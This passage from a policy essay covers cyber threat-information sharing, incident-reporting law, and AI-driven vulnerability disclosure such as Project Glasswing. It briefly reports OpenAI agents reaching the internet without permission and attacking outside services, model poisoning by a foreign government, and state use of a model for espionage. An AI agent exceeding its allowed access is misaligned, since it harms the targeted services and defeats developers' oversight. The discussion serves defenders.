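The argument is weaker for information that only AI companies have. An AI company may see a customer ask its model to rewrite ransomware several days before any hospital sees the result. It may also see attempts to steal the model, which other AI companies would recognize but a water utility would not. Gekker and colleagues argue that a few companies hold much of the most important knowledge, and that existing channels aren't designed to collect it, remove the sensitive parts and pass it on to competitors and customers. They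 mention the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already coordinates some of the leading companies, but think it has gaps in membership, technical depth and day-to-day sharing.

Their own proposal is an AI-ISAC or an equivalent. It would accept reports of near misses as well as attacks, set clear limits on what members share, and prioritize speed over completeness. To discourage free riding, it could charge fees or make access depend on contributions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend an AI-ISAC run by DHS because they worry that a foreign government could secretly train a model to serve it, for example by planting text that the model learns from. AI companies would know if something odd had happened in training, and intelligence agencies might know who was trying to cause it, so each would need to warn the other.

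*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) makes a similar case for a center that combines government and company information about the misuse of AI. Companies and governments have established channels for unclassified warnings in cybersecurity but not for biological misuse. An ISAC that deals only with computer attacks would not fill that gap.

Gekker and colleagues interviewed specialists and then held a workshop in which 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated possible priorities for AI security. Sharing information and incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. It ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for how much others are already doing and how difficult seven other experts judged the work to be. With so few raters, the difference between second and fourth place probably means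 little. Some members of the team work for companies that would profit from certain recommendations, such as more security testing, but their disclosure doesn't list information sharing as one of these conflicts.

The July intrusion gives some support to both sides. The IT-ISAC already had forums for AI threats, but OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that their incidents matched only through a chance exchange about credentials. An AI-ISAC would have done no better unless Hugging Face had sent it the server's name or OpenAI had reported the agents' unexpected internet access. In such cases, which organization receives reports probably matters less than whether companies send any.

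### Warnings across borders

An American ISAC can warn its own members, but AI companies have customers around the world. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

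The Paris Call sets no deadline comparable to the 24-hour limit for notifying WHO of an outbreak, so a company could take weeks to warn others and still keep its promise. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of affected services fifteen days after its agents' attack ended, and it would not have missed a deadline under the Call. The promise could still help if the signers agree in advance on who receives the alerts and what they contain, since a company rarely has time to work that out during an incident.

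The Paris Peace Forum, a French nonprofit, has started a hub through which it aims to form a coalition of companies, governments and independent experts that can respond quickly when an AI-related threat appears, according to CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats*.

### Small members and the end of federal money

American towns, school districts and county hospitals have long relied on the Multi-State ISAC, or MS-ISAC, which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs. Federal money let about 18,000 state and local organizations join for free. CISA cut about $10 million of that support in March 2025 and ended the rest on September 30. The center then began charging for membership.

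A state government can easily pay such a fee, but a town with one computer technician has to pay it from the same budget as road repairs, and the technician has to persuade the council that warnings about attacks elsewhere are worth the money. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five employees who work on security. The smallest members are therefore the most likely to leave, and they are also the least able to replace the warnings they would lose.

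Their departure also hurts the members who stay. Suppose a gang attacks 200 towns, and each town in the ISAC has an independent 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting the attack. If all 200 belong, the ISAC has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one report. If only 50 can afford to stay, the chance falls to 64 percent. Each fee covers part of the ISAC's costs, but it may also drive away a town whose reports were worth more to the other members than the fee.

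In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI that might make up for some of this. State and local governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes, including MS-ISAC members, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, check which are real, decide which to fix first and get help fixing them. The Center for Internet Security (2026) also plans to publish guidance and lessons for organizations outside the pilot. Reliable advice on which five weaknesses to fix this week would be very useful to a technician with a list of 400 possible ones.

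The pilot has no results yet, and its success will depend partly on what the tools cost once it ends. It mostly improves each town's protection of its own systems. A town can fix all five weaknesses without telling anyone else about them, so the pilot could make its participants much safer and still leave the ISAC with fewer reports than it had when membership was free.

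## Why organizations withhold what they know

A hospital that reports a break-in takes on the risks of reporting, while other hospitals get most of the benefit. The report comes too late to protect its own records, which the attackers already have. Patients' lawyers may demand the report and quote it in court, and a privacy regulator may open an investigation. Some patients may move to another hospital, even though that hospital may have had a break-in it didn't report. If the hospital hasn't fixed the vulnerability yet, describing how the attackers got in may also help others break in.

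A hospital that shares details of an attack benefits if another hospital recognizes the gang and knows where else it tends to hide. But it can't count on that, and its lawyers can usually describe the risks of sharing more precisely than its security team can describe the benefit.

### A case in which everyone prefers silence

Suppose ten hospitals each have one break-in a year. Reporting a break-in costs a hospital $60,000 in legal advice, staff time and extra risk of a lawsuit, and saves each of the other nine $20,000. The table gives one hospital's yearly gain or loss in thousands of dollars.

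| | The other nine report | The other nine stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | 120 | −60 |
| It stays silent | 180 | 0 |

If all ten hospitals report, each is $120,000 better off than if all ten stay silent. But whatever the others do, a hospital saves $60,000 by keeping quiet, so none of them reports. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the earlier decision about securing linked networks.

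An organization can benefit from withholding information even when reporting it costs nothing. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modeled firms that learn from each other's security spending. A firm that receives information spends less on its own security because it can reach the same protection for less money. Its protection can end up higher or lower, depending on how the information and the spending combine. Both firms gain if both share, but each would rather receive information than send it, so they won't keep an agreement to share without some added incentive.

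The formula from the earlier two-hospital example shows why organizations withhold what they know. A hospital that gains 10 from a working system wants 90 percent protection, which takes 2.3 units of effort. If two such hospitals share, and half the value of each one's effort reaches the other, each needs only 1.5 units. If one of them stops sharing, its neighbor has to return to 2.3 units. Half the value of that larger effort still reaches the hospital that stopped sharing, which can cut its own effort from 1.5 units to about 1.2.

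Gal-Or and Ghose reached a different result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), which models two firms competing for customers. In their model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other. They also found that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries, even though fierce competitors would seem to have the most reason to keep secrets.

So information can replace spending or add to it. One way it can add is by making each unit of spending more effective, for example by telling a hospital which security hole to close first. If a warning doubles the effect of every unit, a hospital with 10 at stake cuts its spending from 2.3 units to 1.5, because it was already well protected. A clinic with only 1.5 at stake raises its spending from 0.41 to 0.55, because security was barely worth buying before the warning and each unit now buys more protection.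 The clinic's protection rises from 33 to 67 percent.

AI companies are probably closer to the competitive model, because a bank choosing an AI supplier may well ask about security. Emergency patients don't choose a hospital for its security, so hospitals are more likely to treat warnings from others as a way to save money.

### Legal protection and its expiry dates

The main American remedy is meant to reduce the $60,000. Before 2015, a company that shared what it knew risked an antitrust inquiry, a shareholder lawsuit or the exposure of its secrets to competitors, according to CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). The paper gives the example of the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, which a financial industry sharing organization knew about hours before the government did. The organization didn't directly alert the relevant agencies, and the virus reached an estimated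 10 percent of all internet-connected devices. However, the reason may have been that it had nobody to call, rather than that it feared legal trouble.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information with the government or each other. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the main protections. Companies are not liable for sharing information, monitoring their systems or taking certain defensive measures in the ways the Act allows. Sharing doesn't count as an antitrust violation, and the public can't obtain the shared information through disclosure laws. The Act also limits how regulators can use the information against the company that shared it. In return, companies have to remove personal information from what they share.

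Some of this mainly provided legal certainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law, but a company lawyer can rely on a statute more confidently than on a policy statement.

That certainty has since weakened. The Act expired after ten years, and its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but a company deciding in October whether to report a break-in couldn't have known this would happen. In September 2026, another stopgap bill moved the expiry date to December 11,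 as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

The Act has wide support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support one if it included an amendment stopping officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about past work by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the Act's initials. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the agency with the Act and has proposed a ten-year renewal without changes.

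The House included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate did not. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the renewal, arguing that AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Trump administration officials also want a straightforward renewal. Congress had not agreed on one by late November, so the protections will end on December 11 unless it acts.

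It's hard to tell how much damage the lapses did. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's guess that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "80 to 90 percent". Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. In October he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

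Daniel's observation doesn't refute the staffer, because the Act was in force for most of that year. Members of an established alliance also have contracts and habits that outlast a six-week gap. The greatest loss may be the reports that would have come from companies that never started sharing, and nobody can count those.

The Act also predates generative AI and doesn't mention it. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by collecting large numbers of its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on November 20 that experts worry uncertainty about liability is a major reason organizations are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

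The same doubt applies to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to check whether the Act covers their participation and suggests that contracts might fill any gap. But a contract can't override antitrust law, and it binds only the parties who sign it, so it can't stop a patient from suing.

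Even a permanent law could only reduce the $60,000 toward zero. It would give a hospital no positive reason to report, and the hospital's staff would still have to do the work of reporting.

### A room where companies can talk

A power company may be willing to tell officials and its competitors which of its control systems it can't patch, but not if a journalist can request the minutes of the meeting. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the US government to hold open meetings and publish their records.

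For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, or CIPAC, gave companies and officials a forum exempt from those rules. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled it in March 2025. Infrastructure operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat intelligence and support they had relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

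ANCHOR-CI, the replacement for CIPAC, is exempt from the open-meeting law. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* points out that CIPAC also worked outside that law, although CyberScoop describes the exemption as a key difference. The more important changes are in who may attend and who decides. CIPAC's councils mostly followed the 16 official infrastructure sectors, such as energy and health care. ANCHOR-CI adds councils for regions, particular industries and problems that cross sectors, where cloud companies and data centers could fit naturally.

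Industry councils used to organize themselves, but CISA now has to approve the councils, their leaders and their members. A company may be less frank about a slow government warning if the agency that sent it also decides who sits on the council. The notice that created ANCHOR-CI left out many of the detailed rules on membership, records and meetings in CIPAC's charter. HSToday's article is by Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official whose nonprofit promotes coordination across sectors. She therefore has an interest in how these rules turn out, but her concern about independence is reasonable.

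### Compulsory reporting

Governments can also fine organizations that don't report break-ins. If reporting costs a hospital $60,000, as in the example, and a regulator discovers one in ten unreported break-ins, the fine has to exceed $600,000 before reporting is cheaper on average.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Organizations it covers will have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But the duty doesn't begin until CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed one in April 2024, then missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule has been under White House review since October 1, and for now only civilian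 federal agencies must report to CISA.

The proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, including some hospitals that count as small businesses. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reports that CISA could subpoena organizations that fail to report and take them to court. Reports would be exempt from public disclosure requests, and regulators couldn't use them as evidence in enforcement actions. These protections wouldn't cover the break-in itself, so a regulator that found other evidence could still punish a hospital for leaving patient records unprotected.

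Many companies want CISA to narrow its proposed reporting rule. At the agency's public meetings in June 2026, some said the definition of an incident was so broad that CISA would receive too many unimportant reports, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) recount in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. If one in ten covered organizations filed a report each year, CISA would receive about 87 a day. Others worried that a collection of reports on unpatched systems would be valuable to any attacker who stole it. Companies also asked not to have to file duplicate reports. CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has already sent a similar one to another federal agency, but the proposal didn't identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

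A hospital could therefore spend the first three days of an attack writing to several agencies while its staff try to get the laboratory back online. CISA responds that the hospital can send a short report first and add details later, which makes sense if the purpose is to warn others.

Compulsory reports also go only one way, from organizations to the government. The Congressional Research Service contrasts CIRCIA's occasional reports with the continual exchange among many parties that the 2015 Act protects. If CISA receives the hospital's report on Thursday but sends nothing useful to other hospitals, they are no safer, even though the reporting hospital has obeyed the law.

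Europe's equivalent is the NIS2 directive, which covers important organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under the directive, notifying the authorities must not by itself increase an organization's liability. In return for the early warning, the national response team must reply within 24 hours if possible, and must offer guidance if the organization asks for it.

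EU member states had until October 17, 2024, to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. Companies in the EU also complain about having to file duplicate reports, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point through which one report could satisfy several laws.

### Reciprocity, from computer warnings to virus samples

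A sharing group can also exclude members that contribute nothing. In the ten-hospital example, a hospital that reports gains $120,000, while a silent one that loses access to the others' warnings gains nothing. Reporting is the better choice for a hospital if the group catches and excludes more than one in three silent members.

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires companies to contribute intelligence to remain members. This suits security companies, which see attacks every day. But a county hospital may go two years without a break-in, and a group with this rule can't easily tell whether the hospital had no break-ins or didn't report them. If the group demands a minimum number of reports, the hospital can send worthless ones, and if the group excludes the hospital, the other members lose any warnings it might have provided. A fairer rule would give members credit for searching their logs when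 a warning arrives and reporting the result, even when they find nothing.

Reporting a threat can bring punishment, as an example from public health shows. South African scientists identified a heavily mutated coronavirus variant in November 2021, and the country reported it to the World Health Organization on November 24. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five neighboring countries, and the United States, the European Union and others soon added their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

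Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken as early as November 19, before South Africa's announcement. The travel bans therefore fell on the country that had searched hardest for new variants, though this one was already spreading elsewhere. The loss of flights also threatened deliveries of the chemicals South African laboratories needed to keep sequencing. The governments that imposed bans were trying to delay the variant's spread among their own people, and none of them had to consider whether the next country to find a variant would wait a week before reporting it. Similarly, a bank that cuts off a supplier for admitting a break-in gives every other supplier a reason to delay reporting one.

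Organizations may also withhold information because they object to who benefits from it. Early in 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under this agreement, manufacturers that use WHO's influenza network pay yearly contributions, and those that receive samples of viruses with pandemic potential sign contracts promising vaccines, medicines or other help.

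The pandemic agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 would extend this bargain to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least 10 percent of their production and offer the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

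The Assembly left the operating terms to an annex due in May 2026, and countries could not sign the agreement until the Assembly adopted the annex. In the negotiations, many poorer countries wanted binding contracts before companies got access, while richer countries and manufacturers worried that contracts would slow research. Genetic sequences are the hardest part, because anyone can copy a published sequence and design a vaccine without requesting a sample. Computer defenders have the same problem when they share an attacker's address, because others have no reason to offer anything for it once they know it.

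The bargain would have done little about South Africa's immediate problem, because a share of future vaccines doesn't replace the income hotels lost in December. A country that reports promptly would also need some protection against travel bans, or money to cover its losses.

### What a hospital and an AI company would need

A hospital in the middle of an attack would probably value practical help more than immunity. If reporting is the only way to get a response team worth more than $60,000 to the hospital, it has a reason to report whatever the others do. It would also want a single form that every regulator accepts, and a promise that nobody will publish its name while its systems are down. The government could offer all of this without excusing poor security.

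An AI company has a different problem, because its most useful evidence may concern its customers or its own mistakes. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. As CNAS notes, Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring, so the public might never have learned of it if the company hadn't disclosed it. To share such evidence quickly, a company would need to know which parts of a customer's conversations it may pass on and whether discussing that customer with competitors could break antitrust law.

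Near misses need even clearer reporting rules. When OpenAI's staff saw in late May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission, they knew of no victim. A report would have revealed a weakness in the company's testing to its competitors and regulators in order to help companies that the agents might never attack.

American pilots can report unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. AI companies could similarly report to a technical body that removes the company's name and passes on the lesson. But there are so few leading AI companies that competitors might easily guess which one made the report.

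### Objections to broad immunity

When Congress debated the 2015 Act, civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that its definitions were vague and its immunity too broad. A company that wrongly sends a customer's details to the government may be immune from a lawsuit, leaving the customer with no remedy. The government can use what it receives to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking, so a warning system could become a source of warrantless surveillance. The shared information is also exempt from disclosure laws, which makes it harder for the public to find out. According to Lawfare (2025), concerns about the Act's powers were serious enough that Congress gave it an expiry date.

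The main reply to privacy concerns is the Act's record. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) cites a 2023 review that found agencies had removed personal information before sharing. CNAS concludes that ten years of practice have done much to settle those concerns.

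That record is reassuring for addresses and file hashes, which usually contain little personal information. It is much weaker evidence about AI companies, whose warnings might include whole conversations. Companies have to remove personal information only if they know it is personal and it isn't directly related to a threat, so a warning can name a suspected attacker, and some suspects will be innocent. The commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers, and a monitoring system with the same weakness could report a hospital's own security team to the government.

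Immunity may also weaken security. If reporting a break-in excused the negligence that allowed it, a company could spend less on security and promptly report any break-in that followed. Supporters can answer that the 2015 Act protects sharing, and that patients can still sue over the break-in. The risk of excusing negligence is a good reason to keep the protection narrow, but the hospital's lawyers will then still be nervous about sharing.

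Congress can also attach conditions to immunity. A June 2026 draft amendment on AI, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), limits its antitrust exemption if the Federal Trade Commission finds that companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. A similar privacy condition could withdraw immunity from a company that sends a customer's whole conversation when the attacker's address would have been enough.

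## How a discovered flaw gets fixed everywhere

When one hospital is under attack, a warning should reach other hospitals as quickly as possible. A flaw that nobody has exploited yet calls for more care, because an attacker who learns of it before there is a patch can use it against anyone who runs the software. Most security researchers therefore practice coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maintainers privately and tell the public only after a fix is released or a deadline passes.

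This practice developed when flaws were hard to find. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searches open-source software. The project provides the best public record of what happens when finding flaws becomes much faster than fixing them.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

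Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts their connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the files a website uses to prove its identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

After a discovery like this, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Anthropic then sends the maintainers a private report. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to label reports that came from AI and to include a suggested patch where possible. If the maintainers agree with the report, they write or adapt the patch, test that it doesn't break anything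 else and release a new version.

The flaw also needs a name that everyone uses. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which MITRE runs with US government money, gives each publicly known flaw a number. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194. Without the number, a hospital that reads about a "certificate bug" in one place and a "signature flaw" in another can't easily tell whether it has one problem or two. The maintainers usually also publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and the steps users should take.

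A patch protects only those who install it, and for wolfSSL that can take a long time. If a company had built the library into a hospital pump, it would have to put the new version into its own software, test the pump again and send out an update, which the hospital would then have to install on each pump. The hospital may not even know that its pumps contain wolfSSL. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and notes that this doesn't mean many people have installed it.

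### Why deadlines are getting shorter

Without a deadline for making a flaw public, a company can leave a private report unanswered for years while its customers remain exposed. But if the deadline is too short, attackers get the details before customers get a patch. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University chose 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later helped make 90 days the norm.

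Flaws already under attack have a much shorter deadline, because attackers already know about them. Anthropic aims to disclose these after 7 days, and may allow another 7 if the maintainer is working on a fix. Even without a patch, a hospital that knows about the flaw can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine.

In November 2026 both organizations announced that they would shorten their ordinary deadlines. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reduces Project Zero's deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set a limit of 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent in January 2027.

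Both said their main reason was that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance each month of independently finding a particular flaw, keeping it secret for three months carries a risk of about 3 percent, which may be worth taking to give the maintainers time to fix it. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, the risk over three months is about 49 percent. Nobody has measured the real figure, but Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common.

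Software companies raised three objections when Project Zero consulted them. First, an immediate change to the deadline would make flaws public while companies were still learning to fix them faster. Second, companies might put Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws that others had reported. Third, a company with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero's gradual schedule mainly addresses the first and third objections. The second is harder to avoid, since any finder with a strict deadline can push its own reports ahead of others.

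The two policies also treat severity differently. Anthropic gives less serious flaws more time, but Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attack would do, not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. This is a good reason not to assume that a minor flaw will stay secret, but a weaker reason to give it the same deadline as a serious one, because a maintainer with ten reports and time for three should still start with the flaws that could do the most damage.

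### Flaws that many companies share

A single project can fix its own code, but fixing some flaws requires dozens of companies to act together. In June 2017 a Project Zero researcher told Intel, AMD and Arm about what became known as Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting that work early. The researcher had found that a malicious program could use traces of this early work to read passwords and other secrets from memory it wasn't allowed to access.

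The chipmakers couldn't fix this flaw by themselves, because companies that made operating systems, browsers and cloud services also had to change their software. If one of them had published its fix in July, it would have exposed the customers of all the others. They agreed to wait until January 9, 2018, keeping the flaw secret for about seven months instead of three. Project Zero made an exception to its deadline, and still allows such exceptions.

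The companies had to publish on January 3, six days early, because Linux developers work in public and outsiders had noticed them making an unusually large and hurried change to how the system protects its memory. Several smaller cloud companies first learned of the flaws that day, while their largest competitors had been preparing for months. Intel hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team beforehand either.

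Some of the fixes then caused new problems. Microsoft paused its update for some computers with AMD chips because it stopped them from starting, and Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it made computers restart unexpectedly. Seven months of secret work had not been enough to test every combination of chip and software.

A 30-day deadline would be far too short for such a case. Anthropic says it will agree on a separate timetable when a repair requires changing a shared technical standard or when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure. These exceptions are necessary, but they keep some of the most widespread flaws secret the longest.

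### How attackers learn from a patch

An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the new one to see what changed. If the new version checks that a patient's name is shorter than 256 characters, the old version probably fails when someone enters a longer one. The attacker then only has to work out how to turn that failure into a break-in. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Language models have shortened that time so much that Silvanovich treats the delay between a patch and its first exploitation as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model.

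Installing patches is still slow. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. A patch helps attackers before it protects hospitals if attackers need a day to make use of it and hospitals need three months to install it.

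Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, but attackers can still read the new code, and hospitals don't know the update is urgent. Delaying publication of the technical details has a similar weakness. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before releasing the details, so that users have time to update. Project Zero has dropped the same delay because it can give users a false sense of secrecy.

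Project Zero now publishes a flaw's details a fixed number of days after reporting it, regardless of when the patch appears. The table shows how long users would have to install a patch before then.

| The company releases its patch on | Old rule | 90 days from the report | 30 days from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 30 days | 80 days | 20 days |
| Day 60 | 30 days | 30 days | None, details out 30 days earlier |
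| Day 89 | 30 days | 1 day | None, details out 59 days earlier |

Under the old rule, the 30 days started with the patch, so a company that finished early gave its customers no extra time to install it. Now each day the company saves gives them another day. The change rewards fast companies, but it also hurts the customers of slow ones, who didn't write the software and often can't easily replace it.

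### The Glasswing backlog

On May 22, six weeks after the project began, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked the company to slow down. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw.

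Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still well inside the 90-day window, so many more patches should arrive soon. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. And the project was adding work to an already overloaded system. Bruce Schneier was unconvinced. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details.

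Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding. When it later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company hasn't changed its account. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

By November, the ledger held 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and not yet reported 193. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The count comes from a review by the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes.

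The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 patched flaws for the same date, November 2. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, says this count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the company's harsh tone. The 629 figure seems the better measure of repair, so the following comparison uses it. The May figures for reports and patches cover flaws of every severity and come from a copy of the dashboard's text in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

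| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found in open-source software | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic's first explanation was partly right, because many more patches arrived and the patched share of the reports doubled from 6 to 12 percent. But the number of unpatched reports tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

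Some of those reports don't need a patch, though. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without the usual outside check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from the company. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could track, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. If other maintainers rejected unchecked reports at the same rate as curl, about 2,000 real flaws would remain, and clearing them would take about 20 months. One project's rejection rate is weak evidence about 680 projects, but the backlog is large with or without this adjustment.

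A second queue has formed, made up of possible flaws that nobody has yet confirmed or reported. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its computers could find possible flaws faster than its people could confirm them. The maintainers of the affected software can't begin to fix a flaw in this queue because nobody has told them about it.

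The wolfSSL flaw was in billions of devices before Mythos Preview found it, and an attacker could have found it first. But each unpatched finding adds to a list that someone has to keep secret, because an attacker would much rather steal confirmed flaws than search for them. If attackers independently find 1 percent of the 4,458 each month, they learn about 45 a month. Finding flaws twice as fast without fixing more of them makes the list longer and doesn't protect any hospitals.

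Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, which suggests that other people are already finding the same flaws. Anthropic's own models may have found some of them twice, but VulnCheck warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it. That is reassuring when the other finder is a maintainer, but an attacker wouldn't report the duplicate.

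In June, VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic publishing them, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic has now given maintainers with overdue high- and critical-severity reports another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports under its new rules. Waiting was probably better for users than publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws over the summer, but maintainers have less reason to meet a deadline if missing the last one had no consequences.

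### A record year for everyone

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the year's flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 it had counted by November 9. By mid-November, the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Epoch AI examined disclosures by 21 large organizations, including Microsoft and Red Hat, and agrees that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase.

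The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, or 1,400 of every 100,000. If that share holds and the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited roughly doubles too. Because the share is low, defenders can set priorities, but they have to find out which flaws attackers will use. A county technician with 400 unpatched flaws, for example, can expect attackers to use five or six of them.

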